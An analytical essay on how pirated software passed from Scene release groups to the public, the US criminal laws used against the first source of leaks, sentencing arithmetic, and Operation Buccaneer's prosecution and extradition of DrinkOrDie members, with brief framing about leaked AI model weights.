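# Prosecuting the First Source of Pirated and Leaked Software, and What It Implies for AI Model Weights

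## How pirated software travels from its first source to the public

Warez is copyrighted software, games, films or music that people copy and distribute without permission, usually after removing the copy protection. Much of it starts in the Scene, a closed and competitive network of groups that prepare and trade warez, mostly for reputation and for access to each other's files. The Scene grew up on dial-up bulletin boards in the 1980s and moved to the internet in the 1990s. To stop piracy at its source, police in several countries raided the Scene's leading groups from 2001 on, and prosecutors charged employees who had leaked their employers' products.

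Developers of AI models now face a similar problem. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, so one leaked copy may be enough. The relevance of the piracy cases to this problem depends on who obtained the first copies and how many people handled them before they reached the public.

### One program, step by step

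A release group is a team that makes the first unauthorised copy of a work available. It might want, for example, an engineering design program that its maker has finished but not yet put on sale. The U.S. Department of Justice's undated page *Illegal "warez" organizations and Internet piracy* describes in four stages how such a program reaches the public. *Release Groups & Digital Copyright Piracy* (Basamanowicz, 2011) adds detail from the court files of 94 defendants in three federal operations between 2001 and 2005.

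A supplier, who is a group member or contact, first obtains the original software. The slowest way is to buy it on the day it goes on sale, which anyone can do and the police cannot detect. Some suppliers get it sooner through their jobs, for example at the software company, a disc-pressing plant or a magazine that receives review copies. The U.S. Department of Justice said suppliers were often company insiders with access to final versions. Other suppliers break into company servers, pay with stolen card numbers, or request a copy in the name of an invented firm. The supplier then uploads the program to the group's drop site, a private server where members leave files for one another.

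A cracker picks it up there. The program probably checks at startup for a valid serial number or a dongle (a small hardware key that plugs into the computer), and the cracker has to defeat that check. This is hard, as Eve (2021) explains in *warez*, because the cracker has only the machine instructions, not the readable code, in a language such as C, from which they were produced. Somewhere in those instructions is a branch that sends the program to a routine that blocks the user if the check fails and otherwise lets it carry on. The cracker must find the branch and alter it so that the program carries on whatever the check returns. Software makers add further checks for this kind of tampering, so every change risks triggering another one. Few people can do the work. Of the 94 defendants Basamanowicz studied, five were crackers and 16 were suppliers.

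A tester then tries the program and sends it back to the cracker until it runs properly. Nearly anyone can test a game, but a design program needs a tester who uses such software. According to court files, the group Legends Never Die found a man who used design software at work and had come across the Scene while looking for a copy to practise on at home. The group asked him to test its cracked versions, and he got the software he wanted and an account on a server full of other releases. Groups take testing seriously because other Scene members "nuke" a faulty release, sites delete it, and the group loses standing.

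The packager needs no special skill beyond knowing the rules, which are detailed. One Scene magazine from 2010 specified compressed files of 15 megabytes each for a CD-ROM and 50 for a DVD. Small files let several couriers upload the same release at once. The packager also adds an information file that credits the group. According to the Justice Department, the whole process through first distribution can take a matter of hours.

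To publish the package, the group then copies it into hidden folders on its topsites, which are private, fast file servers. A command in a chat channel makes the folders visible to everyone with an account, a moment members call the "pre". A topsite needs a lot of storage, a very fast connection and an operator who can keep it hidden. Around 2000, many topsites were on university networks because universities had the fast connections, Eve writes. Relay machines concealed a site's real address, and the site accepted logins only from addresses already on file.

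Couriers then race each other to copy new releases from one topsite to the next, earning credit toward downloads with each upload. A courier needs a fast connection, accounts on several sites and a lot of free time. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Defendants Sentenced to Prison in Federal Online Piracy Crackdown* (2006), a finished package reaches secure servers around the world within minutes and public file-sharing networks hours later.

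Eve ranks the layers between the topsites and the public as a pyramid. Invitation-only boards, whose members store files on hacked servers, are directly below the topsites. Private file-sharing sites come next, then public ones, and people who sell copies are at the bottom. A release moves down when someone with access to one layer copies it to the next.

The department's timings are approximate, with no logs or samples to support them, and they probably fit some works better than others. In *Copyright Piracy and Links to Crime and Terrorism*, his testimony to Congress as a senior Justice Department official, Malcolm (2003) said music could take hours or "days" to reach public networks. Basamanowicz, drawing on earlier writers, adds that films and music, which many people want, travel down the distribution chain quickly, while niche software can take longer. The engineers' program might reach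 every topsite within hours but still take some time to appear where an ordinary engineer could find it.

One person sometimes filled several of these roles. A senior member of the group Fairlight, who edited a video game review magazine, supplied, cracked, tested, packaged and distributed a release by himself. But the larger groups had ranks. Malcolm described a typical one as having one or two leaders, two or three council members who ran it from day to day, twelve to fifteen staff who did most of the release work, and between twenty and eighty ordinary members who helped occasionally. Many members knew each other only by screen names.

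### Why members took part

Malcolm told Congress that release groups typically did not pirate for profit and that parts of the Scene despised anyone who did. *Warez Trading* (Goldman, 2004) calls the activity a non-commercial hobby. The clearest exceptions in the court files are suppliers. Two film critics sold advance review discs to groups, and one sold an estimated 117 films before their DVD release.

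Writers disagree about why most members of the Scene, who were unpaid, took part. The U.S. Department of Justice ranked the chance to download from archives that held 10,000 to 25,000 titles each above thrill, comradeship and fame. In *Order in the Warez Scene*, Chandra (2016) examined 18,398 information files from 432 groups that released PC games and concluded that reputation within the Scene was the main motive. Eve agrees, and thinks members cared relatively little about the files themselves.

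Neither side's evidence is neutral. Groups use information files to boast, so anyone who studies them will find people who care about their reputation. Prosecutors had a reason to stress access, because a 1997 US law had widened "financial gain" to cover bartered copies. Reputation and access are also hard to separate as motives, because groups that gain status by performing well also get accounts on better sites. Motives seem to vary by role too. The tester at Legends Never Die wanted software for his job, while a cracker for an offshoot of Fairlight told the court that he enjoyed the intellectual challenge and the company of like-minded people. Tougher copy protection may attract crackers like him, and Chandra reports that each new scheme set off a race to break it first.

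In that race, only the first group to release a working version of a title got the credit. A group that came second had released a "dupe", or duplicate, and lost reputation even if it had not known about the other version.

Many groups did not want the public to have their releases. Apocalypse Production Crew, a music group, told the people who received its files to keep them off file-sharing networks. The game group RiTUEL objected in its information files to any listing on websites, file-sharing networks or newsgroups, and said it left the spreading to others. Anyone the Scene caught selling releases could expect a lifetime ban. Eve reads this hostility to selling as caution more than principle, since sales attract the police. The releases leaked to the public anyway. A group could decide when its copy appeared on the topsites, but it had very little control over how the copy spread after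 that.

### The case for striking at the top

Source enforcement means investigating and prosecuting the people who make the first unauthorised copy available. For the engineers' program, those are the supplier, the cracker, the tester, the packager and whoever directs them. Downstream enforcement means action against those who host, index or pass on copies that are already available, such as the operator of a file-sharing site. The pre separates the two. Topsites belong to both categories, because the first copy appears there and later copying starts from it. Couriers are downstream, although prosecutors often charged them together with release groups.

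The argument for prosecuting the first source rests on an estimate, reported by the U.S. Department of Justice, that about eight to ten of the largest release groups in the world were responsible for the majority of pirated software, games and films on the internet. Malcolm said it was "generally agreed" that most pirated works online came from such groups. In press releases from 2005 and 2006, the department again described release groups as the original source of a majority of the works, but didn't say how many groups it meant. When prosecutors indicted eight alleged distributors, an official said that the charges "strike at the top of the copyright piracy supply chain", according to the news report *Warez Warriors Wrapped Up by Feds*.

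Malcolm described a typical group as having between 35 and 100 people, so ten groups would have at most a thousand members, perhaps two hundred of them staff and leaders. Napster, the first file-sharing service to reach a mass public, had about 50 million users within months of its launch in 1999. If nearly everything those users shared came from a few hundred hobbyists, a few well-chosen arrests should cut off the supply to everyone else. Officials did not state that conclusion so directly. It is an inference from what they said, but their talk of a supply chain is hard to make sense of without it.

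The argument could apply only to new works, as Malcolm conceded, because copies already released stay on the internet after their source is gone, and each can be copied again. He said that for a small company that depends on one or two products, the damage is irreversible once the first copy appears.

There are reasons to doubt the claim even for new works. The department gave no method for its estimate of eight to ten groups, and later writers who repeat the figure, including Basamanowicz, cite the department, so they add no independent support. Goldman notes that an industry group claimed in the late 1990s that warez trading caused a third of the world's software piracy losses. This figure and the department's can both be right, since one measures a share of losses and the other a share of works, but the industry's figure suggests that plenty of piracy had little to do with the Scene.

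If ten groups chase the same game, the duplicate rule lets only the first release it. The winners therefore account for most releases, while the losers have unreleased cracked copies or could make them. Even an accurate estimate of the winners' share is weak evidence of how many releases would be lost if police arrested them. The raids could still fail because the next group would be only a day behind.

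The best argument for arresting members of piracy groups is that some roles are hard to fill. Suppliers with inside jobs and skilled crackers are both scarce, and Basamanowicz suggests that police target the crackers in prominent groups. However, his analysis also finds that law enforcement can see only the supply and distribution steps. Cracking happens in private, between people who already trust each other, so police would have to infiltrate a group to identify its crackers. We would need to compare release counts from before and after the raids to tell whether the arrests reduced the flow of releases.

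The chain has also become less rigid since the department made its estimate. Scripts have gradually taken over the couriers' work. Eve writes that the Scene officially disapproves of them but uses them widely. Groups outside the Scene now post a large amount of cracked software and games directly to the web, so a copy can reach the public without passing through a topsite. Film and television groups often copy from streaming services instead of discs. Any subscriber to those services can play the original on the day it appears, so the hard part is breaking the encryption rather than finding a supplier. Many viewers also watch on unlicensed streaming sites and never download a file.

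## The criminal laws used against first release

Until 1997, release groups were largely safe from prosecution under US criminal copyright law because they mostly gave their copies away. Since Congress first made infringement a crime in 1897, prosecutors had needed to prove that the defendant infringed for some kind of commercial or financial gain. A 1994 case against a student exposed this gap in the law.

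### United States v. LaMacchia

David LaMacchia, a 21-year-old student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the university's network to run a bulletin board called Cynosure. According to Judge Stearns's *Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss (United States vs. D. LaMacchia)* (1994), users uploaded programs such as Excel 5.0, WordPerfect 6.0 and the game SimCity 2000 to one address, and LaMacchia moved them to a second, where anyone with the password could download them. The indictment put the copyright holders' losses at more than a million dollars but did not allege that LaMacchia had sought or received anything for himself.

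LaMacchia had no profit motive, which criminal copyright infringement then required, so prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to commit wire fraud. The wire fraud statute covers schemes to defraud that use interstate communications, even if the defendant sought no personal profit. The government argued that LaMacchia had schemed to deprive software makers of their licence fees.

Stearns dismissed the charge in December 1994. He relied on *Dowling v. United States* (1985), in which the Supreme Court reversed a man's convictions for transporting stolen property, namely bootleg Elvis Presley records. The Court reasoned that infringement is not ordinary theft, because the infringer does not take control of the copyright or wholly deprive the owner of its use. It also held that Congress had set the penalties for infringement carefully, and that prosecutors should not get around them with a more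 general law.

Stearns thought the same reasoning applied to wire fraud. Silence can be fraud if the defendant had a duty to speak, but LaMacchia owed the software makers no such duty. Under the government's reading, home users who copied a single program could also have faced a felony charge carrying up to five years in prison.

He had little sympathy for LaMacchia, whose alleged conduct he called "heedlessly irresponsible" at best. He wrote that criminal penalties should probably apply to willful, repeated copying of software even without a commercial motive, but that creating them was up to Congress. The government decided not to appeal, according to a press report cited in *United States v. LaMacchia*, a note on the case in a Harvard law journal.

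### The No Electronic Theft Act

Congress responded in December 1997 with the No Electronic Theft Act. According to *Criminal Copyright Infringement*, a chapter of the Justice Department's 2006 manual for prosecutors, the government must prove under the amended law that a valid copyright existed, that the defendant infringed it, and that the infringement was willful. Prosecutors must also show either that the defendant acted for gain or that the copies were worth more than a set amount.

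Commercial software nearly always has a valid copyright, and anyone who uploads a program makes a copy of it. Tying the upload to a person is harder, since the defendant can claim that someone else used the account. To prove willfulness, prosecutors in most courts must show that the defendant knew the copying was unlawful and did it anyway. Goldman thinks Scene members could hardly deny this, because they had no interest in trading files that were free to everyone.

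The Act widened "financial gain" to include receiving, or expecting to receive, anything of value, including other copyrighted works, so the Scene's system of exchange became evidence of financial gain. In *United States v. Slater*, a member of Pirates With Attitude argued that the group's trading was non-commercial because nobody paid to download. According to Goldman, the appeals court said the argument barely passed "the straight-face test" because members worked for the group in return for access to its software. A courier who earns download credits by uploading seems to be in the same position.

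The Department of Justice's *Prosecuting Intellectual Property Crimes*, the 2013 edition of its manual, advises prosecutors not to allege gain under this definition merely because someone downloaded free copies for personal use. Everyone who infringes gets that benefit, so counting it as gain would erase the distinction between copying for gain and other copying.

If there was no gain, the government can prosecute based on the value of the copied works. It is a crime to reproduce or distribute copyrighted works with a total retail value of more than $1,000 within any 180-day period. The offence becomes a felony at ten copies worth $2,500 in total. The manual gives the example of a business program whose new version sells for $200 and whose old version sells for $100. Twenty pirated copies of the new version are worth $4,000 and support a felony charge, while twenty of the old version are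 worth $2,000 and support only a misdemeanour. LaMacchia's board allegedly caused losses of a million dollars, so it would have passed either threshold easily.

Goldman objects that the threshold is far too low. It equals $5.56 of willful copying a day, which he thinks many ordinary Americans exceed, though he considers their risk of prosecution effectively zero. The statute text that FindLaw marks as current in January 2024 still sets the threshold at $1,000, although inflation had cut the real value of that amount nearly in half by then.

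Prosecutors were slow to use the Act, which Congress had aimed at organised software piracy. They had won no convictions by May 1999, when a congressional subcommittee demanded to know why. They won the first that August, against a University of Oregon student whom Goldman describes as a small-time trader and an easy target.

### Cracking and conspiracy

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 made it unlawful to circumvent technology that controls access to a copyrighted work, or to supply tools for doing so. Prosecutors can charge a cracker under it without counting or valuing copies, because the offence is complete once the cracker has broken the protection. According to the Department of Justice, fair use, which allows some unlicensed copying, is not a defence, because the ban applies regardless of what anyone does with the work afterwards.

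However, circumvention is a crime only if the defendant acts willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain (Counsel Stack, *Criminal offenses and penalties*). A cracker who works alone for the intellectual challenge and gets nothing in return has broken civil law but not criminal law. Accepting topsite accounts for the work leaves a cracker much more exposed to prosecution, because the 1997 definition of financial gain applies here too.

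In group cases, prosecutors came to favor charging conspiracy, which is an agreement to commit a federal crime followed by some act to carry it out. In 2001 they charged all nine alleged members of the group Fastlane with conspiracy to infringe copyright, and eight of them also with infringement. LaMacchia had also faced a conspiracy charge, but it failed because the conduct he allegedly agreed to was not a crime.

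The Department of Justice manual gives two practical reasons to charge conspiracy. First, the charge has no threshold of copies or dollars, so prosecutors must prove what the members agreed to do but don't need a separate total for each person. This helps when records don't show who copied what within a given 180 days. Second, the charge reaches members abroad. US copyright law generally stops at the border, but a foreign member can be guilty of conspiracy if someone else in the group acts inside the United States.

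A third reason is that release groups divided their work. A tester may never have sent a file to anyone outside the group, and a supplier may have handed over only one disc. A conspiracy charge holds each of them responsible for the joint plan.

### Works not yet on sale

Before 2005, prosecutors had trouble valuing a work that had no retail price yet. The Family Entertainment and Copyright Act, which took effect in April 2005, removed the need to do so in felony cases. The act makes it a felony to willfully release a work "being prepared for commercial distribution" over a network that the public can reach, even if the release is a single copy of a cheap game.

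The law covers software, music, films and other audiovisual works that the owner reasonably expects to sell but has not yet put on the market. A film that is in cinemas but not yet on sale for home viewing also counts. The law does not cover books or photographs. The infringement must be willful, but prosecutors need only show that the defendant knew or should have known the work was meant for sale. The Department of Justice calls this "essentially a negligence standard".

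This offence fits pre-release piracy closely, but it applies less neatly to the first release, because topsites are private. The department argues that a network can be "accessible to members of the public" without being open to everyone, and gives a university network and a password-protected website as examples. That argument is weaker for a server with a few dozen vetted users. It is also unsettled whether making a file available is enough without a download, so the department advises prosecutors to show actual downloads where they can.

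### Trade secrets and economic espionage

An employee who leaks an unreleased program may also have stolen a trade secret. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Even when dismissing the LaMacchia case, Stearns cited a 1990 ruling that contrasted copyright with confidential business information, which the law clearly recognises as property. Goldman thinks trade-secret law could cover many of the Scene's most coveted releases, because their makers had not yet published those versions.

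The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two offences with different intent requirements. For theft of trade secrets, the defendant must intend to convert the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and must intend or know that this will injure the owner. An employee who leaks a program only to embarrass the company arguably lacks the first intention. For economic espionage, the defendant must intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or an organisation or agent acting for one, but the benefit need not be economic. Neither offence depends on copyright, so both could apply to AI model weights even if copyright does not protect them.

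### From retail value to months in prison

The table gives the longest prison term for a first offence. The copyright terms come from the United States Code's *Criminal infringement of a copyright* (2018).

| Offence | What the government must prove about intent | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright felony for gain | Willful, and for commercial or financial gain | 5 years |
| Copyright felony without gain | Willful | 3 years |
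| Copyright misdemeanour | Willful | 1 year |
| Pre-release distribution on a public network | Willful, and knew or should have known the work was meant for sale | 3 years, or 5 if for gain |
| Circumventing copy protection | Willful, and for commercial or financial gain | 5 years |
| Conspiracy to commit a felony | Agreement to commit the crime | 5 years |
| Theft of trade secrets | To benefit someone other than the owner economically, knowing or intending harm to the owner | 10 years |
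| Economic espionage | Knowing or intending that a foreign government or its agent will benefit | 15 years |

For the copyright felonies and for circumvention, the maximum doubles for a repeat offence.

Few defendants get the maximum sentence. Judges start from the federal sentencing guidelines, which turn the facts of a case into an offence level and that level into a sentencing range in months. The ranges have been advisory since 2005. In copyright cases the level depends heavily on the "infringement amount", which is generally the number of infringing copies multiplied by the retail value of each.

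Suppose an engineering design program is due to go on sale for $3,000. A group member with no criminal record uploads it before then in return for topsite access, and prosecutors can tie 50 copies to him, making the infringement amount $150,000. Under the guidelines in force from late 2005 to 2015, his offense level starts at 8. It rises by ten because the amount is between $120,000 and $200,000, by two because the work was unreleased, and by two because he uploaded it, for a total of 22. A prompt guilty plea would normally lower the level by three to 19, where the range is 30 to 37 months.

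If the court instead valued the copies at what the downloaders paid, which was nothing, the amount would add no levels and the total would be 12. The plea would reduce that to level 10, which carries 6 to 12 months. The choice of price therefore accounts for about two years in prison. The dollar bands have risen since 2015, so the same amount now adds fewer levels.

Until 2000, the sentencing guidelines based the infringement amount on the price of the pirated copy. The Department of Justice notes that this made the amount zero when people distributed software for free. The US Sentencing Commission, which writes the guidelines, then changed the rule so that courts value any digital copy at the price of the original.

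The usual objection is that this overstates the loss, because many people who take a free copy would never have bought the program. Goldman makes this point in discussing fair use, arguing that many traders never open the files they collect and that a release may circulate largely among people who would not have paid for it. He accepts that some downloaders use pirated copies in place of the original, and that commercial pirates get copies to sell from the Scene.

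According to the Department of Justice, the Commission reasons that a digital copy is a perfect substitute for the original, so each sale of a copy displaces a legitimate sale. The department adds that owners lose control over how their property is used, whether or not they lose a sale. Judges can sentence below the range if the amount overstates the harm.

I don't think the substitution argument succeeds.

 

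A perfect copy does not necessarily replace a purchase, though it could. The Commission recognised this for physical counterfeits when it declined to value steeply discounted fakes at full price, because many of their buyers would not, or could not, have bought the real thing. The same reasoning applies more strongly to free downloads, which are discounted even further.

The number of copies is also open to dispute. In the Pirates With Attitude case, the government claimed the software was worth over $10 million, but the court valued it at $1,424,640. According to Goldman, the court counted the 3,947 files on the server when agents seized it, while the FBI had proposed 34,582. He thinks the true retail value in such cases is probably far higher than the official figure, because prosecutors can count only the copies they can connect to a defendant.

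That limit matters most for the people at the source. A supplier may make one copy of a $3,000 program, while strangers make thousands more after it leaks. A court can hold the supplier responsible for foreseeable copying by the rest of the group, but generally not for what strangers do later. Estimates of the harm from pre-release piracy varied widely, and the Commission settled on using the expected retail price and adding two offense levels.

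## Operation Buccaneer and the DrinkOrDie group

On 11 December 2001, police in six countries searched homes, businesses and universities for computers used by several release groups, including DrinkOrDie, which was known for expensive business software. US Customs agents had spent 14 months undercover preparing for the searches, which were part of Operation Buccaneer. According to the US Department of Justice's October 2002 overview, *Operation Buccaneer*, this was the first federal prosecution to successfully target the suppliers, crackers and leaders of several top groups. The court papers are detailed enough to follow source enforcement from the undercover work to the prison terms.

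### A group of about 60 people

Customs officials told the trade magazine eWeek that DrinkOrDie began in Moscow in 1993 and quickly spread beyond Russia. The group claimed to have released Windows 95 two weeks before Microsoft did. The US Department of Justice's *Federal Law Enforcement Targets International Internet Piracy Syndicates* (2001), published on the day of the searches, put its membership at about 40. By May 2002 the department counted about 65 members in more than 12 countries, while other court papers gave a figure of around 60.

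The group had the usual four ranks. John Sankus, a 28-year-old from Philadelphia, co-led the group and managed it day to day. The other leader in the court papers is Hew Griffiths, who lived with his father on the coast north of Sydney. Griffiths joined as a courier, rose to the council around the summer of 1998 and became co-leader in early 2001.

Many members worked with computers for a living, and the group made use of their jobs. Richard Berry, the chief technology officer of a streaming company, ran relay machines for three of the group's file servers. Michael Kelly, a network administrator at a leasing firm, wrote the automated programs that guarded the group's servers and chat channels. Members who looked after corporate or university networks hid the group's machines on them, which gave the group fast connections for free. According to the US Department of Justice's *First Defendants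 in One of the World's Most Sophisticated Internet Piracy Syndicates* (2002), investigators found such machines at Bank of America, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of California, Los Angeles.

Members discussed group business only in chat channels that required an invitation. They encrypted their email with PGP, a program that scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it, and sent it through a private mail server. The file servers checked both passwords and internet addresses. Griffiths trusted these precautions enough to tell an online news outlet in 1999 that he would never be caught.

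The group also kept monthly reports of its releases. According to *United States of America v Griffiths* (2004), a Federal Court of Australia ruling on whether Australia could extradite Griffiths, these reports listed more than 275 programs that the group had cracked and released between November 2000 and 11 December 2001, or nearly five a week. Papers in another member's case give more than 270 titles for November 2000 to October 2001.

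In that shorter period a single supplier, Nathan Hunt, provided more than 120 titles, over two-fifths of the group's output. That supports the argument that some roles matter far more than others. It does not show how long the group would have needed to replace him, and the group had other suppliers, including employees of software companies. DrinkOrDie was also a small part of the Scene by volume. Its releases for the whole year would have made up less than 3% of an archive of 10,000 titles, the low end of the Justice Department's range for such archives. However, archives also held older works, films and games.

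### How agents built the case

The undercover work started in October 2000. The Customs Service led it, together with the Justice Department's computer crime section and federal prosecutors in eastern Virginia. Officials published little about their methods, so the most useful record is the evidence they sent to Australia when they requested Griffiths's extradition.

Much of the evidence came from the group's own records. When a new program was ready, one of the leaders, usually Griffiths, announced it to the staff by email. Dawn Gable, the Customs agent in charge, used these emails to compile a list of every program the group had released since November 2000, along with each program's maker and the email that proved its release.

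Gable also described a telephone conversation on 9 September 2001 in which Griffiths led other members through the group's business, and she set out the remarks attributed to him. To link him to particular copying, prosecutors pointed to a user called "ParisAngel". Griffiths had given this person access to a server, and 1,899 titles had then passed to or from the account. Eleven members admitted the conspiracy after the searches, and prosecutors attached statements from four of them. The Register (2004) reported that some members had agreed to testify against Griffiths in return for lighter punishment.

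None of this explains how agents read encrypted mail. Crikey's opinion piece *Australian software pirate keelhauled to America* (2007) attributed the claim that Griffiths co-led the group to an informer from the Scene, whom US Customs paid $100 an hour. The piece was attacking the extradition, but an informer could explain it, because encryption doesn't protect a message from a recipient who is working for the police. The Justice Department also said in 2001 that the investigation had led to "infiltration" of other top groups. Once eleven members had confessed, though, the case against Griffiths didn't depend on one paid witness.

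The agents then had to search everyone at the same time, because one warning in a chat channel would have let the others wipe their disks. The number of warrants was 58 in the first announcement and about 70 in later ones. According to the US Department of Justice, 17 of the searches took place abroad, in the United Kingdom, Australia, Finland, Sweden and Norway. In the United States, Customs agents from 25 field offices took part in the searches, and lawyers from 19 US Attorneys' offices helped obtain the warrants. Police seized more than 100 computers.

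Investigators also seized several of the Scene's largest archive servers, many of which held 2,000 gigabytes or more. The seizures removed a store of copies and part of the members' reward. The targets included courier groups, such as RequestToSend and RiSC, as well as release groups, such as Razor1911 and RiSCISO. Buccaneer therefore mostly targeted the source of pirated software, but it also targeted some downstream distribution.

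### Bandwidth and Digital Piratez

Attorney General John Ashcroft announced about 100 search warrants on 11 December, but only 58 of them were part of Operation Buccaneer. The rest came from two separate undercover investigations.

In Operation Bandwidth, investigators from the FBI, the Defense Department and the Environmental Protection Agency set up their own warez server. Over two years, more than 200 people used it to transfer over 100,000 files, including more than 12,000 separate programs, films and games. Agents ended the operation with over 30 searches in the United States and Canada. This method produces good evidence because investigators own the server and can log everything on it. But it catches anyone who wants access to a server, including people who may not have supplied or cracked anything. The investigators also helped pirated works circulate for as long as the server ran.

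Digital Piratez was closer to Buccaneer. FBI agents from Boston spent a year undercover inside several warez organisations and targeted both server operators and the groups that cracked software. The operation was much smaller than Buccaneer, with nine warrants and three consent searches, and all the computers were in the United States.

### Convictions and prison terms

The American cases moved quickly. Sankus pleaded guilty to conspiracy on 27 February 2002, eleven weeks after the searches, and a judge sentenced him in May. By July prosecutors had 16 convictions. By June 2007 they had more than 30 felony convictions in the United States, and courts abroad had convicted another 11 people, according to the US Department of Justice's *Extradited Software Piracy Ringleader Sentenced to 51 Months in Prison* (2007).

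| Defendant | Role | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Hew Griffiths | Co-leader of DrinkOrDie | 51 months |
| Sean Breen | A leader of Razor1911, a game group | 50 months |
| John Sankus | Co-leader of DrinkOrDie | 46 months |
| Sabuj Pattanayek | Council member and leading cracker | 41 months |
| David Russo | Tester | 13 months and a $6,000 fine |

Breen's sentence is hard to compare with the others because the US Department of Justice announced a single sentence for his software piracy and for cheating the equipment maker Cisco out of hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of hardware, which he resold. The other sentences are easier to compare and reflect each defendant's rank and role. Sankus got more than three-quarters of the five-year maximum for conspiracy. Pattanayek, a 21-year-old Duke University student who took part in nearly every stage of the release work, got only five months less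 (US Department of Justice, *Member of "DrinkOrDie" Warez Group Sentenced to 41 Months*, 2002).

Russo, a 50-year-old from Rhode Island, tested cracked programs on his home computer in return for unlimited downloads from the group's servers. His sentence of thirteen months in federal prison was heavy for that role, even though he admitted uploading or downloading thousands of pirated works over a year.

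The prosecutions produced a little over 40 convictions, spread across several groups. Even if everyone convicted had belonged to DrinkOrDie, about a third of its members would have gone unconvicted, so the true share must be higher. The searches still ended DrinkOrDie as an organisation, because they removed its leaders, its main supplier and its best-known cracker at the same time. The Scene continued, and federal agents raided it again in 2004 and 2005.

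### The extradition of Hew Griffiths

Griffiths was a British citizen who had moved to Australia at age seven. He was unemployed, had no passport and had never been to the United States. Australian police seized his computer in December 2001, but Australia did not charge him. A grand jury in Virginia indicted him in March 2003 for conspiracy and copyright infringement, and the United States asked for his extradition that June.

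Australian law allowed extradition only if Griffiths's conduct would also have been a crime, punishable by at least a year in prison, had it taken place in New South Wales, where the hearing was held. This rule, called double criminality, exists so that a country need not hand someone over for conduct it does not think deserves punishment. The rule was written for the usual case, in which the suspect acted in the country requesting extradition and the court imagines the same conduct happening at home, but Griffiths had done everything in Australia.

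For that reason the magistrate, Daniel Reiss, refused the request in March 2004. He doubted that a rule for treating foreign conduct as if it had happened in Australia could apply to conduct that had physically happened there. He also would not count what other members had done in America as part of Griffiths's own conduct.

Justice Jacobson of the Federal Court reversed the decision in July. He reasoned that a conspiracy continues as long as its members are carrying it out, and that each member who acts on the plan acts on behalf of the rest. The indictment listed five such acts in Virginia, so the court should treat the offence as one committed in the United States. He then considered the reverse case, in which Griffiths was in America and had agreed with others to copy Australian works through a computer in Australia, where his accomplices carried out the five acts. That would plainly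 be a crime in New South Wales, so the request met the test.

This argument relied mainly on the conspiracy charge. Without it, the court would have had to rely much more on what Griffiths himself did at his keyboard. Deakin University's *New article by @DeakinCrim's Sally Kennedy and Ian Warren* (2022) summarises research that similarly finds that the charge and the broad wording of Australia's statute both favoured extradition. The court did not have to decide whether Griffiths was guilty, because Australian extradition law excludes evidence of innocence at that stage. Prosecutors needed only to describe the alleged conduct clearly.

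Griffiths appealed to the full Federal Court and lost, and the High Court refused to hear his case. Justice Minister Chris Ellison could still have stopped the extradition but chose not to. Officials flew Griffiths to the United States in February 2007, three years and eight months after the request. He had spent nearly three of those years in Australian detention. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in April, prosecutors dropped the infringement charge, and in June a judge sentenced him to 51 months. With credit for time served, he had 15 months left. According to Remedy Australia, which follows up United Nations findings against the country, he was released early, in January 2008, and returned to Australia that March.

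Critics asked why Australia had not tried him itself. The columnist Martin (2007) reported that Peter Young, a senior New South Wales judge, called it "bizarre" to extradite people to a country they had never visited for acts done wholly outside it. Martin added that British members of the group had faced trial in Britain. Another commentator, in Crikey, had little sympathy for a man who had flouted the law and boasted about it, but thought Australia could have charged him because his acts were crimes there too. The maximum sentence in Australia would have been five years, compared with ten for the two American charges.

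In public, US officials mostly stressed that they could prosecute offenders abroad. Assistant Attorney General Alice Fisher said in a U.S. Department of Justice statement that Griffiths had claimed to be beyond American law, and that "today, we have proven otherwise". Chuck Rosenberg, the US Attorney in the case, warned people who stole intellectual property from the other side of the world that "we can and will reach them". Robert Wiechering, one of the prosecutors, told Law Journal Newsletters (2007) to expect more extraditions.

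That shows the United States could get custody of Griffiths, which nobody disputed by then, but it is not a reason to try him in Virginia. Jacobson's ruling gives a better reason: the group's drop site was on a server at MIT, several of the people who ran the group with Griffiths were American, and they carried out part of the plan in Virginia. But the British members belonged to the same conspiracy, so the argument would have applied equally to them. The critics seem to be right that a trial in Australia was the obvious alternative, and it would probably have been faster.

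The extradition did not reduce the supply of pirated software, because DrinkOrDie had already been closed for more than five years when Griffiths arrived. Any benefit had to come from deterring others. The harm to weigh against that benefit is that Griffiths, an unemployed man with no criminal record, was held for almost three years before trial.

In October 2014 the UN Human Rights Committee found that this detention had violated his rights. It found that Australia had not shown why it needed to hold him for so long when reporting requirements or a financial guarantee might have been enough, and that he had no effective way to challenge the detention in court. The Committee said he was entitled to compensation, which Remedy Australia lists as still unpaid. The finding concerned how Australia held him, not whether the United States had jurisdiction, and it doesn't condemn all long detention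 before extradition. In July 2025 the Committee rejected similar claims from another man, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Vasiljković v Australia (2853/2016) Views of 10 July 2025*.

### Fifty million dollars or five

Officials gave very different figures for the damage DrinkOrDie did. The largest is more than $50 million. Another, $2.5 million to $5 million, comes from plea agreements and measures something different.

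The $50 million is an estimate of the value of the pirated works that the group caused people to copy and distribute. Wiechering gave the figure in his extradition affidavit and said it covered the three years before December 2001. Law Journal Newsletters, describing the government's case in 2007, applied the same amount to 1993 through 2001. Neither account explains how the figure was calculated, and no Australian court checked it, since the evidence was not in question there.

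In his plea agreement, Russo admitted that DrinkOrDie had caused software companies between $2.5 million and $5 million in losses, the US Department of Justice reported. Sankus had agreed to the same range a year earlier, but the Department's *Leader of Internet Software Piracy Organization Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy* (2002) describes it as the damage attributable to his own actions during the period charged. A co-leader and a tester can hardly have done equal damage, so the range must be a figure for the group that prosecutors applied to each of them. The round limits also suggest that the range is a step in the sentencing guidelines' loss table. If so, the two sides only had to agree on which step applied, not on an exact loss.

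According to the indictment, the roughly 275 programs in the monthly reports were worth more than $1 million, or about $3,600 each, which looks like the price of a single copy. At that price, the plea range would cover at most five copies of each program. If the group released software at the same rate for three years, the $50 million would cover fewer than twenty copies of each program released in that time.

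Both numbers are tiny for a group whose releases, by the Justice Department's own account, reached hundreds of illegal sites within hours. One copy of each program from a single year's releases on each of a hundred sites would be worth over $100 million. Even the larger figure therefore can't include all the copies that strangers later made, and neither figure measures lost sales.

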